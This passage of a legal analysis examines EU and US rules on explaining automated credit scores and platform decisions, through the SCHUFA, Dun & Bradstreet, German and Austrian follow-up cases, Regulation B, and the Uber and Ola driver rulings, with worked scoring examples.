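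Readers would still need to know that the published code is the code in use. Civio asked for the version "currently in production", but any later update would make that copy outdated. Outsiders therefore also need a way to run the same test cases through the published code and the live system and compare the results.

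## The EU right to an explanation of a credit score

A household refused the Spanish electricity discount can at least compare its circumstances with the published conditions. No statute sets out who should get a loan or a phone contract, so a person refused one depends on the company to explain how it judged her. Two CJEU rulings settle who must give her that explanation and roughly what it must contain. In December 2023 the Court held that a credit bureau can make an automated decision just by producing a score. In February 2025 it held that the bureau must then explain how it arrived at the score.

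### The bureau that said it decided nothing

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how likely people are to pay. It puts a person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes she will behave as the group did, which is also how COMPAS predicts reoffending. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, concerns a woman identified as OQ. A lender refused her a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong.

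SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and said it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

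The clearest duty to explain the logic applies only to decisions covered by Article 22 of the GDPR, so it mattered whether SCHUFA's scores were covered. Everyone agreed that the scoring was automated profiling. The Court had to decide whether a score is a "decision" and whether it affects people seriously enough. It noted that the GDPR does not define "decision" but that its preamble allows one to "include a measure", and it considered the word broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay. On the effect, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. It concluded that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

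The Court was worried about a gap in the law. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who scores below 50, and a bureau gives an applicant 40. The bank can tell her that 40 is less than 50, but only the bureau knows why she got 40. If the bank's refusal is the only decision, the bureau can say that it decided nothing and so doesn't have to explain the logic behind her score. The Court therefore placed the duty to explain on the bureau, which has the information.

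The CJEU's ruling also brought the bureau under the prohibition in Article 22, so SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions, such as authorisation by law. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring, because the statute regulated how businesses use scores and not how bureaus create them. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether it did.

How far the ruling reaches depends on how lenders behave. The score counts as a decision because of the finding about the banks' practice, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. The Court didn't set a percentage of cases in which a bank must follow the score. A bank that overrides one low score in a hundred clearly draws strongly on the scores, but a bank that approves half of its low scorers after reading their bank statements probably doesn't. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026),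 has since required proof of a concrete decision about the person, not just the possibility that somebody used her score.

The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* had told judges not to let a risk score determine a sentence. The CJEU accepted that a score may determine who gets credit if one of the exceptions applies, and held that the duty to explain applies to exactly those scores. But it did not say what SCHUFA had to tell OQ. A court in Vienna had already asked the CJEU what such an explanation must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

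### A very good score and a refusal

An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on a credit assessment by Bisnode Austria (now Dun & Bradstreet Austria). The scoring company answered CK by giving her a score and saying that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In its request to the CJEU, Vienna's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), noted that this score indicated particularly good credit, even though the company's assessment had led the operator to refuse her. The court thought it highly likely that the company's answer was untrue.

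Even a true statement about equal weighting would have told her very little. Suppose the company turns her age, sex and address into values from 0 to 100 and averages them:

score = (age value + sex value + address value) / 3

With equal weights, values of 60, 60 and 0 give her a score of 40. If the address value were 90 instead of 0, she would score 70. The weights are the same in both cases, so to understand her score she needs to know that the company gave her address a 0.

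In 2019 a federal court gave the company two weeks to provide meaningful information or a proper reason for withholding it, but did not specify what the information should include. The Vienna judges had to enforce that order, with a daily penalty if the company disobeyed. Austrian law required them to state precisely what the company had to do, so they appointed a university professor to work it out.

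### The expert's list

The expert wanted CK to receive enough information to redo the calculation herself: the data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The company would also have to state the lowest and highest possible value for each factor, and where the next value up or down begins. For example, CK might learn that an address can be worth anything from 0 to 100, that hers is worth 0, and that the next district is worth 45.

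The rest of the list was meant to establish whether the company was telling the truth. The company would have to list the scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after CK's, and extend that period if there were fewer than 100. It would then document all of them in the same detail as hers, or at least 25 chosen by the court. It would also have to explain any score that its formula failed to reproduce. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the company's systems.

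The comparison cases matter because many explanations can fit a single score. CK's score of 40 could have come from a formula that averages three values or from a rule that gives everyone in her district 40. Her neighbours' scores would show which one the company used.

The CJEU did not adopt the list, and it answered in more general terms:

| What the expert wanted CK to receive | What the CJEU held |
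|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor | She must be able to understand which of her data the company used |
| The mathematical formula | A complex formula is not an explanation by itself, and the company need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm |
| The value she received for each factor | No ruling on this item, but the company must explain how it actually reached her result |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | No ruling on this item, but it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result |
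| Other people's scores, for comparison | No ruling that she may see them; if the information due to her includes other people's protected data, an authority or court weighs the interests |

This is partly because the CJEU interprets EU law, while national courts apply it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU's adviser, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), doubted that it could specify the items in as much detail as the Vienna judges wanted. The judges therefore still had to decide what CK should receive.

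### What "logic involved" means

The CJEU began with the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", whose wording varies between language versions. For "meaningful", some versions use a word closer to "useful" or "relevant", and others use one closer to "important". The CJEU treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both intelligible and worth having. For "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version uses a word for principles. The CJEU used both, and held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to obtain the result.

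The Court then reasoned that the explanation is mainly meant to let a person contest the decision, since she can hardly use her rights under Article 22 without understanding the reasons for it. The Court described the right as covering both how the mechanism works and the result it gave, so a company owes some system-level and some decision-level explanation.

This purpose also limits the form an explanation can take. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easy to access. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the process does not meet that standard, because the person still couldn't tell why she was refused. A company also can't refuse to explain its model on the grounds that it is too complicated. A company with a very complex model therefore owes a short explanation, even though an accurate one may not exist. The Court did not discuss whether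 the available technical methods can produce one.

The published English text requires that the person can understand which of her data the company used, but it oddly omits how the company used them. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", as does its German press release. Press releases are not binding, but a company would be unwise to rely on the omission and send only a list of data, because it would still have failed to explain the procedure it applied.

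Within two weeks of the ruling, in a circular of 11 March, Austria's data protection authority told the credit industry that the ruling sets a high standard, that a blanket description of scoring will probably fall short, and that the answer must deal with the individual's own case (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It warned that it could fine companies that failed to give the information or to cooperate. The circular is firmer than the judgment in one respect, since the CJEU never mentioned standard-form answers, but the authority's position on them follows from the judgment's words "actually applied".

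### Counterfactuals and the score that did not match

The Court did suggest that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. In the example, the company might tell her that she would have scored 55 instead of 40 if she had lived in the next district. She would learn that her address had counted heavily against her. If the company had an old address on file, she could correct it, and if the address was right, she could argue that it should matter less.

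*The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary on the Swiss banking-law site CDBF, endorses this method. *Explaining credit scores* (Langenbucher and Bauer, 2025) notes that outsiders usually can't reconstruct a whole model from explanations of this kind.

However, CK wanted a phone contract, and a score of 55 is useful to her only if the operator would have accepted it. Langenbucher and Bauer observe that there were arguably two automated decisions, the score and the operator's refusal, which presumably followed from a fixed minimum. Only the score was before the Court. A scoring company that doesn't know the operator's minimum can't tell her what would have got her the contract, so in practice she may need an explanation from the operator as well.

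The Court also considered two possible reasons why CK was refused despite her good score, without deciding what had happened. The company might have sent the operator a different profile from the one it gave CK, in which case she is entitled to see the profile the operator received. Or equal weighting might produce a different result from the company's real method. The company must then explain the difference and describe how it obtained the real result, so it can't satisfy the GDPR by explaining a calculation it did not use.

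CK also has a general right under Article 15 to see her personal data, whether or not anyone made an automated decision. She can use it to check, for example, whether the company has her date of birth right.

### When the company claims a trade secret

The Vienna judges reported that Austria's supreme court regards profiling algorithms as trade secrets, and that companies regularly cited secrecy to justify giving people a rudimentary answer or none. An Austrian statute supported this practice by generally denying people access to their data where access would endanger a trade secret.

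The CJEU accepted that data protection is not an absolute right and may be restricted to protect companies' legitimate secrets and other customers' privacy. But any restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and under the GDPR's preamble, weighing these interests should not result in "a refusal to provide all information". The Court had already held, in a case about evidence in litigation, that a judge may examine personal data before releasing all or part of it to the other side. It extended that approach to explanations, so a company that wants to protect its secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests. The Austrian statute could not prevent this review, because it fixed the outcome before anyone had examined the facts.

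In CK's case, a judge might let her see the value assigned to her own address and the next value up, but keep the values for the rest of Austria secret, which would protect most of what a competitor might want to copy. Richard de la Tour expected conflicts between explanation and secrecy to be uncommon, because he thought companies mostly want to protect technical detail that people could not understand without expertise and are not entitled to see. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, worries that weighing secrecy against access could hinder accountability, and argues that secrecy should justify a refusal only in exceptional cases.

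The main advantage of confidential review is that the company no longer judges its own claim to secrecy. But the CJEU left much of the procedure open and set no deadline for handing over the material. The Vienna judges had also asked for a minimum that the person must receive even when the rest stays secret, such as the input data, the influence of each variable and the reason for her rating, but the CJEU did not set one. The judges had feared that if only the authority or court could see inside this "black box", she might be unable to contest the decision. An authority that takes the duty to explain seriously should be able to avoid that, but the ruling leaves this to the authority's judgement.

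### Whether she can check what she is told

Richard de la Tour had proposed that the information should be both intelligible and complete enough for the person to verify that it is accurate and that there is an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The CJEU followed much of his opinion but did not include the completeness test in its answer.

The omission is the most serious weakness of the ruling. A false explanation breaks the GDPR because it does not describe what the company actually applied. But CK found out that something was wrong only because she had been refused despite a very good score. If the company had sent her a poor score and an invented reason for it, she would have had no grounds for suspicion. The Vienna judges made the same point when they asked what the right would be worth if companies could give false answers undetected.

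They had also suggested that the authority or court examining a secrecy claim could check whether the company's account is true. The CJEU's answer mentions only the weighing of interests. Data protection authorities have the power to investigate further, though the ruling does not oblige them to. The expert's comparison cases would be a practical way to do this. An authority could take 25 other people's files, apply the formula the company had disclosed to it, and check whether the results match the company's scores, without showing CK any of those people's data.

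A true explanation can also mislead. Langenbucher and Bauer warn that a company that produces its own counterfactuals can choose the ones that make it look best. Suppose CK needs a score of 50 to get the contract. With her values of 60, 60 and 0, she would reach 50 if her address were worth 30 or if her age were worth 90. A company that doesn't want to discuss how it treats poor districts can truthfully tell her that an older customer would have passed. Without access to the model, she can't tell that the company chose this explanation over the one about her address.

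Their remedy is a neutral intermediary, probably a public body, that inspects the model and produces standard explanations for anyone who asks. This would address both selective and false explanations, but it would add a lot of work for authorities that, according to Metikoš, are already overloaded. For a score with only a few factors, a simpler rule might remove most of the problem by requiring the company to report every factor that would have reversed the result by itself. CK would then hear about her address as well as her age.

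Langenbucher and Bauer also object that the Court measured intelligibility by what an ordinary consumer can follow. A consumer association or a statistician could explain a formula to CK and find faults that she would miss, but only if they can see it. The Vienna judges had likewise assumed that a person might bring in an expert. Richard de la Tour answered that plain explanations are more meaningful to most people than mathematics, and that companies may volunteer the technical detail as long as they explain it. His argument supports requiring a plain explanation, but it is a poor reason to deny the formula to someone who has an expert ready to read it. The CJEU held only that a complex formula is not enough, which does not strictly mean that a company may always withhold one. But it also quoted guidelines under which companies do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, so a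 claimant who asks for it probably has a weak case.

The Court also did not give CK a right to validation evidence. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU said that a national law authorising such scores must require appropriate statistical methods, and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. A regulator can enforce these duties, but that ruling does not entitle the person to see test results either. If the company explains, clearly and truthfully, that her address lowered her score, CK can argue that it is unfair to judge her by her neighbours, but she still cannot tell whether people in her district actually miss more payments than people elsewhere.

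## What a refused credit applicant must be told

The CJEU left national courts to decide what a credit bureau must tell a refused applicant in its letter. Two German courts have since written fairly detailed lists of what the letter must include. Other judges in Germany and Austria have refused to order any explanation because the applicant had not proved that a score decided the outcome. American law requires lenders to give reasons to everyone they refuse, so applicants there do not have to prove that a score was decisive.

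### The Wiesbaden judgment

OQ's case against the Hessian data protection commissioner went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which ruled on 19 November 2025, according to the index of the law journal HessVBl (2026). The court announced the ruling on 19 December, and some summaries give that as the date of the judgment.

According to the trade publication PPC Land, OQ applied in July 2018 for a €5,000 loan from EasyCredit, a service of the German lender TeamBank. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which put her in the category "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank refused her. SCHUFA had no record of her ever missing a payment, and she had met her mortgage commitments.

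OQ's score of 86% meant that SCHUFA expected about 14 in every 100 people like OQ not to pay as agreed, which is worse than the score sounds. The score came from a scorecard made only for EasyCredit, which attracts riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans do, and it was harsher than SCHUFA's standard score for banks.

When OQ asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the figure, the company listed the types of data it uses in general and pointed to explanations on its website. The commissioner accepted this in June 2020, agreeing that SCHUFA would lose a competitive advantage if it revealed its weights. The court did not accept it. General information is not enough, according to the summary of the court's press release in IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), and SCHUFA must describe the procedures and principles it applied to OQ in particular. It has to tell her:

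- which of her data it used, and whether her neighbourhood affected the score;
- why those data help to predict whether someone will repay;
- which factors influenced the score most, in order;
- how changes to individual data would alter the score;
- why 85.96% counted as a "significantly increased to high risk".

SCHUFA may withhold its formula, including the exact weights and how factors interact. It may also withhold who is in OQ's comparison group and how those people paid in the past. The second exception matters more to her. SCHUFA must tell her why a new bank account, for example, predicts missed payments, so she can dispute the reasoning, but it can withhold the payment histories that would show whether it does.

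TeamBank said the score was only one factor, alongside others such as income and debts. The judges thought the bank relied on it enough for Article 22 to apply. They reasoned that a lender uses a special scorecard because the standard one does not predict well enough for its customers, so the lender will give the result a lot of weight. They also saw no plausible need for so much secrecy, since SCHUFA had announced in April 2025 that it would introduce a score people could calculate themselves.

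The court required the commissioner to take action against SCHUFA but let the commissioner choose the measures, so the judgment itself did not give OQ the explanation she had been requesting for more than seven years. The court also allowed an appeal, including one directly to Germany's Federal Administrative Court.

### The score without each item

The regional court in Bayreuth had already ordered something more exact in April 2025, in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). A woman had applied to one bank after another for loans of around €2,500 to €3,000, and they had all refused her, mostly without reasons. For each of 19 enquiries, the court ordered SCHUFA to state the score it had sent, the data it had used, and what the score would have been without each item of data. The effect of an item is then:

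effect of item = score with all items − score without that item

If removing similar items one at a time makes no difference, SCHUFA has to remove them together. Suppose the woman has two unpaid bills, and either one is enough to put her in the worst category. Removing only one would change nothing, so if SCHUFA tested them separately, it would wrongly tell her that unpaid bills did not matter.

The court thought this format was fair to both sides. A formula is useless to an applicant but useful to a competitor, and the court did not think anyone could rebuild SCHUFA's system from the scores with items left out. It also said that SCHUFA's market position probably depends less on its software than on the many businesses that report data to it. The court awarded the woman €3,000 for the powerlessness she felt at not knowing which data counted against her, although it thought the banks might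 well have refused her anyway.

She got less than OQ in one respect. She had asked how much a lender could learn from the probability, and the court answered that a probability is a probability and that weighing it was up to the banks. That answer would not have helped OQ understand why 86% was a bad score.

### Proving that the score mattered

OQ and the woman in Bayreuth could each point to a specific lender that had refused them. The man who sued SCHUFA in *Rechtmäßigkeit automatisierter Bonitätsscoreerstellung* (LG München II, 2025) had more trouble. He said he had lost a flat because of his score, but he could not remember whether he had shown the landlord the page with the score. He also mentioned a car loan, but that lender had only asked for a larger deposit, and had done so because of a particular negative entry. Finally, he produced a letter refusing him finance for a virtual-reality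 headset, in which the lender called the refusal a decision under Article 22.

The court found that the letter did not show whether the lender had seen a SCHUFA score. Without proof of an automated decision based on the score, SCHUFA did not have to explain the logic behind it. The court also accepted that the algorithm was a trade secret. The court may be right about the headset, but if so, the man should have asked the lender, which had more or less admitted that it owed him an explanation.

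The Munich court also applied an older German rule that a company has answered a request for information once it presents its answer as complete, even if the answer is wrong. This part of the ruling is harder to defend, because a wrong answer breaches the GDPR under the CJEU's ruling.

German courts have disagreed about how much an applicant must prove. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the regional court in Leipzig required only an abstract risk that lenders would follow the score, while appeal courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific proof. The Bayreuth court took a middle position. It required the applicant to show that a lender had refused her after receiving a score, and then presumed that a lender who pays for scores relies on them. SCHUFA could have rebutted this presumption with evidence from its customers but offered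 none.

OLG München's *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2025) sets out the case for demanding proof. The appeal court doubted that banks usually follow the score, since German law requires them to consider other things too, such as income and security for the loan. It also pointed out that an applicant knows which contracts he asked for and can call the lender's employee as a witness. This is true, but calling a bank clerk as a witness is a lot of trouble for a small loan, whereas SCHUFA has a contract with the lender and can just ask. The Bayreuth presumption seems better because it puts the burden on the company that can easily get the evidence.

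On 21 October 2026, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, set aside four judgments in cases against SCHUFA, which a court in Dresden must now hear again (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that SCHUFA had already given these claimants tables of their scores, the types of data behind them and the associated default risks, but they wanted to know the scoring method. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) explains that whether they can get more depends on whether a business based its decision decisively on the score. The abstract risk accepted in Leipzig is therefore no longer enough. But the court also strengthened consumers' position on questions of proof (Hesse, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, 2026), which may matter more in practice than the test itself.

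In August 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the credit bureau KSV1870 had to explain the procedures it had applied, PPC Land reports. That November the same court ruled against a credit bureau, unnamed in the published text, over a mail-order company's 2019 enquiry about a customer. The company used credit scores to decide who could pay by invoice or in instalments. The bureau objected that it was being asked to explain a decision it might have encouraged "somehow, somewhere, sometime". In June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) agreed with the bureau and set the ruling aside, because the lower court had found that a bad score *could* lead to an automatic refusal but not that anyone had refused this customer.

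That reading of the GDPR is reasonable, but it leaves a gap. A shop can hide the "pay by invoice" button from customers with low scores, and a customer who never saw the button cannot point to a refusal in court.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA's own new score may help more people than these judgments do. The company had been producing six scores for different industries from more than 250 criteria, according to slides by Blasek (2025). In 2026 it moved to a score with twelve published criteria. Each criterion earns a published number of points, and the score is their sum:

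score = points₁ + points₂ + … + points₁₂

Anyone with a copy of their data can do this addition. If SCHUFA has the wrong date for a house move, the person can see how many points they lost because of it. They don't have to sue first or prove that a lender relied on the score. SCHUFA can supply a system-level explanation (the table of points) and a decision-level explanation (the person's own row of points) at once. The expert in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* had wanted much the same for CK.

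Applicants cannot tell from the published points whether people with few points default more often, or what minimum a particular lender requires. The points also would not explain a scorecard made for one lender, like the one that produced OQ's 85.96%. And a score with twelve criteria may predict default less accurately than one with 250. If it does, some people who would have repaid will get worse scores than before, although they will be able to see why.

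### Specific reasons in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements it, an American lender that refuses credit must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. This applies whether a program or a loan officer made the decision, so most of the argument in the German and Austrian cases would never arise in the United States.

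Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be the "principal" ones. The lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must be factors that the scoring system actually scored, if the lender used one. The commentary also states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The lender can therefore give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

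The format is short and easy to enforce, but it gives applicants little information. An applicant who reads "length of residence" can check whether the lender has the right address history, but she cannot tell how much her length of residence mattered or how long she would have to wait.

When lenders started using complex models, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, tried to make the reasons they give applicants more informative. In a 2022 circular, it took the position that lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. Its 2023 circular dealt with lenders who tick whichever reason on the regulator's sample form comes closest. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

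The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025. The main point of the 2022 circular still seems to follow from Regulation B, because a lender that cannot find out why its model refused an applicant cannot truthfully state the principal reasons. The 2023 circular is a bigger loss, because it explained how specific a reason had to be when the model used unusual data.

### The new duty on European lenders

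Since 20 November 2026, European lenders have had a duty that also avoids the argument over Article 22. Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data. The processing does not have to decide the outcome. The consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes the right to:

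- get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- give her own point of view;
- have the lender review both the assessment and the decision.

If the man in Munich applied for his headset loan today, he could ask the lender to explain its assessment without first proving what role a score had played. A bank that weighs a score alongside income and debts would also have to explain its assessment, even though Article 22 might not apply.

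However, the directive puts the duty on the lender, which may be able to explain how it used a score but not how the bureau arrived at it. The CJEU closed this gap in the SCHUFA ruling, but only where Article 22 applies. The directive also covers only credit, so it would not have helped CK with her phone contract.

### One refusal, explained four ways

Suppose a lender gives each applicant up to 100 points and requires 60. One applicant's oldest account is 14 months old, and five lenders have made enquiries about her in the past six months. She scores 52:

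| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Points missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | 8 | 30 | 22 |
| Recent enquiries | 6 | 25 | 19 |
| Payment record | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Time at address | 8 | 15 | 7 |
| Total | 52 | 100 | 48 |

The lender could send her any of these notices:

| Notice | What she reads | Which rule it would satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | "We calculate scores by a recognised statistical method from data such as accounts and payment history. Yours was below our minimum." | None of them, although the Hessian commissioner accepted a similar answer in 2020 |
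| US-style reasons | "Principal reasons: age of accounts; number of recent enquiries." | Regulation B |
| Ranked factors | "You scored 52 and needed 60. You missed 22 points for the age of your accounts, 19 for recent enquiries and 7 for time at your address. You got full points for your payment record." | Regulation B, and the ranking that the Wiesbaden court requires |
| Counterfactual | "With two recent enquiries instead of five, you would have scored 60." | Possibly the CJEU's test by itself; only one part of what the Wiesbaden court requires |

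To satisfy the Wiesbaden court in full, the lender would have to combine the last two notices and explain why each factor predicts repayment and what a score of 52 means. The same letter would probably satisfy Article 18(8) if it also explained how the score affected the decision, but courts have not yet decided how much detail the article requires. Sending only the counterfactual would be risky in the United States because it leaves out the age of her accounts.

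The ranking of reasons depends on which comparison the lender uses. Account age comes first if the lender counts the points she missed, but the commentary on Regulation B also allows it to compare her with applicants who only just passed. If they averaged 14 points for account age, 17 for enquiries, 20 for payment record and 10 for time at address, she is 6 points behind them on account age and 11 behind on enquiries, so enquiries come first. Both rankings are accurate. A lender should say which comparison it used, and a regulator should probably make every lender use the same one.

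The choice of counterfactual also matters. The applicant needs 8 more points. Fewer enquiries would be enough, and so would an older account if, say, a four-year-old one earns 16 points. A longer time at her address would not be enough, because even the full 15 points would take her only to 59. If a lender had to report every factor that could have reversed the decision by itself, it would list enquiries and account age. She can reduce her enquiries by not applying for more credit for a while, but she can only wait for her account to age.

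The Bayreuth format would give her yet another explanation. Suppose the program gives someone with no enquiries all 25 points, and someone with no account zero points for account age. She would have scored 71 without the enquiries and 44 without the account. She would correctly conclude that the enquiries lowered her score and that having an account raised it. But she would not find out that she had lost 22 points because of the account's age, more than for anything else on the list.

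## Uber and Ola drivers blocked by software

While the credit bureaus mostly argued about how much they had to explain, Uber argued that it did not have to explain its software's logic at all to the drivers it had dismissed, because its employees had made the decisions. An Amsterdam court accepted this argument in 2021, but an appeal court rejected it in 2023.

Uber and Ola run apps that match taxi drivers with passengers. Both controlled drivers' data from the Netherlands, so drivers from Britain and one from Portugal sued there. Worker Info Exchange, the group that brought the cases, describes three of them in its press release *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023). In one, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts. In the other two, six drivers sought data from Uber and three sought data from Ola.

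### What the software does

Uber's fraud software checks drivers' activity against dozens of rules, according to *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati. Cancelling several trips in a short time, for example, may suggest "cancellation fraud". Suppose a rule flags anyone who cancels three trips in ten minutes. A driver whose phone keeps losing its connection could trigger it as easily as one who is cheating. The record of his cancellations would be correct, so someone would have to ask him what happened to find the mistake.

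Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" for each driver and kept a profile of the driver's earnings, and it used both in allocating work.

Uber's "batched matching" groups nearby drivers and passengers and looks for the best set of pairs. Suppose it minimises total waiting time. Driver A is 2 minutes from one passenger and 3 from another, while driver B is 4 minutes from the first and 10 from the second. Sending A to the first passenger and B to the second gives a total wait of 2 + 10 = 12 minutes, while swapping them gives 3 + 4 = 7. A loses the nearer trip because of where B is, which he could not work out from his own data. Uber also used software to set prices before each trip ("upfront pricing") and to calculate drivers' average ratings.

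### The 2021 rulings

The Amsterdam District Court decided all three cases in March 2021. Uber told the court that the software only raised a signal, which a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making* reports that the court considered this "meaningful human intervention". Article 22 of the GDPR therefore did not apply, and Uber did not have to explain the logic.

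*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) points out that Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and that the drivers had not contested Uber's account of its review. The same rule worked against Uber in February 2021, when it did not appear in a case brought by another group of drivers. In a default judgment, the court treated their dismissals as solely automated and ordered Uber to restore their accounts within a week (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). Neither ruling tested what Uber's reviewers actually did.

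In the data cases, the court found that the drivers had not shown that trip matching affected them significantly. It said the same about Ola's earnings profiles, detection of irregularities and trip allocation. But the court held that Ola's software made a significant automated decision when it deducted money from drivers for trips it classed as invalid. Ola had to tell the drivers the main criteria and what role these played in the decision, so that the drivers could check whether it was correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed that no court in Europe had previously recognised such a right under the GDPR.

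### Why the human review did not count

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for the drivers on most points. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes how the court approached the dismissals. Uber said in its own privacy statement that it made automated decisions when deactivating users for fraud. Its messages to the drivers did not mention anything specific they had done.

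Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. The judges found that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

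One of the four drivers lost. Uber had told this driver what the alleged misconduct was, and nobody disputed that it had held an interview before closing the account. The judges thought this made real human involvement plausible.

The court wanted evidence of how Uber's procedures had worked in these cases, but Uber only described the procedures, although it was in the best position to prove what its employees had done. The court did not find that the reviewers had approved every flag without reading it, and a careful employee in Kraków may sometimes be able to recognise fraud from trip records alone. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports Uber's reply that its processes were robust and included meaningful human review, and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers.

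The court also took a broader view of what counts as a significant effect. Closing an account affects a driver's income, and an accusation of fraud could also affect a taxi licence. Pricing software has little effect on any one trip, but the judges considered the system as a whole because it applies to every passenger. If the software reduced a driver's pay by 50 cents per trip, the driver would lose €2,500 a year, assuming 20 trips a day and 250 working days.

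### What Uber and Ola had to explain

| System | What the companies had to tell the drivers |
|---|---|
| Uber's fraud software | The factors behind the dismissal, their weights at an aggregate level, and the personal data on which Uber based it |
| Uber's trip matching | How it uses automated decisions and profiling to allocate work |
| Uber's upfront pricing | How it uses drivers' data and profiling to set pay |
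| Uber's ratings | The logic behind a driver's rating |
| Ola's fraud scores and earnings profiles | How it uses them in automated decisions about work and fares |

The information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. This combines an explanation of the system (the factors and their usual weights) with an explanation of the individual decision (the driver's own data). The driver with the bad connection might learn that cancellations count heavily and see when his own occurred, so he could compare those times with his phone records.

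However, the court read Article 15 narrowly, so the right covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, accepts that the wording is unclear but prefers a broader reading, which Austria's data protection authority had adopted in 2020. Metikoš worries that software can play a crucial part in a decision even if a person takes it. Under the narrow reading, a company that improves its human review may no longer have to explain its software. The driver who got an interview lost the claim to the software's logic because of this reading.

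The SCHUFA ruling, eight months later, may help such drivers. It held that a credit score is itself a decision when lenders draw strongly on it. A driver could argue that the same is true of a fraud flag if reviewers almost always follow it. But the SCHUFA case involved a score passed from one company to another, so it is uncertain whether courts would apply the ruling when the same company produces the flag and acts on it.

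### Fraudsters and trade secrets

Uber objected that an explanation would help fraudsters avoid detection, as the Dutch government had argued about SyRI, and would let competitors copy its methods. The appeal court answered that the exception Uber relied on in Article 15 applies to copies of personal data, not to information about automated decisions. Dutch law allows further restrictions to protect others' rights, but only if they are necessary and proportionate. According to Metikoš, the judges thought withholding everything was neither, since the companies could give a partial explanation and still protect their secrets.

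The court did not show that disclosure would be harmless, but its order limited the risk. A company can tell a driver that repeated cancellations count heavily without revealing that the limit is three in ten minutes. A fraudster could still learn something from that explanation, particularly by comparing it with those given to other dismissed drivers. The court let the companies decide what to hold back, but *Dun & Bradstreet* later gave that decision to authorities and courts.

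### The dispute over compliance

Uber did not give the drivers what the court had ordered. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), describes a district court ruling of 5 October 2023 about two of the dismissed drivers. Uber had told them more about its human review, but nothing about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the automated part. It again argued that its employees had made the decisions, although it had already lost that argument on appeal.

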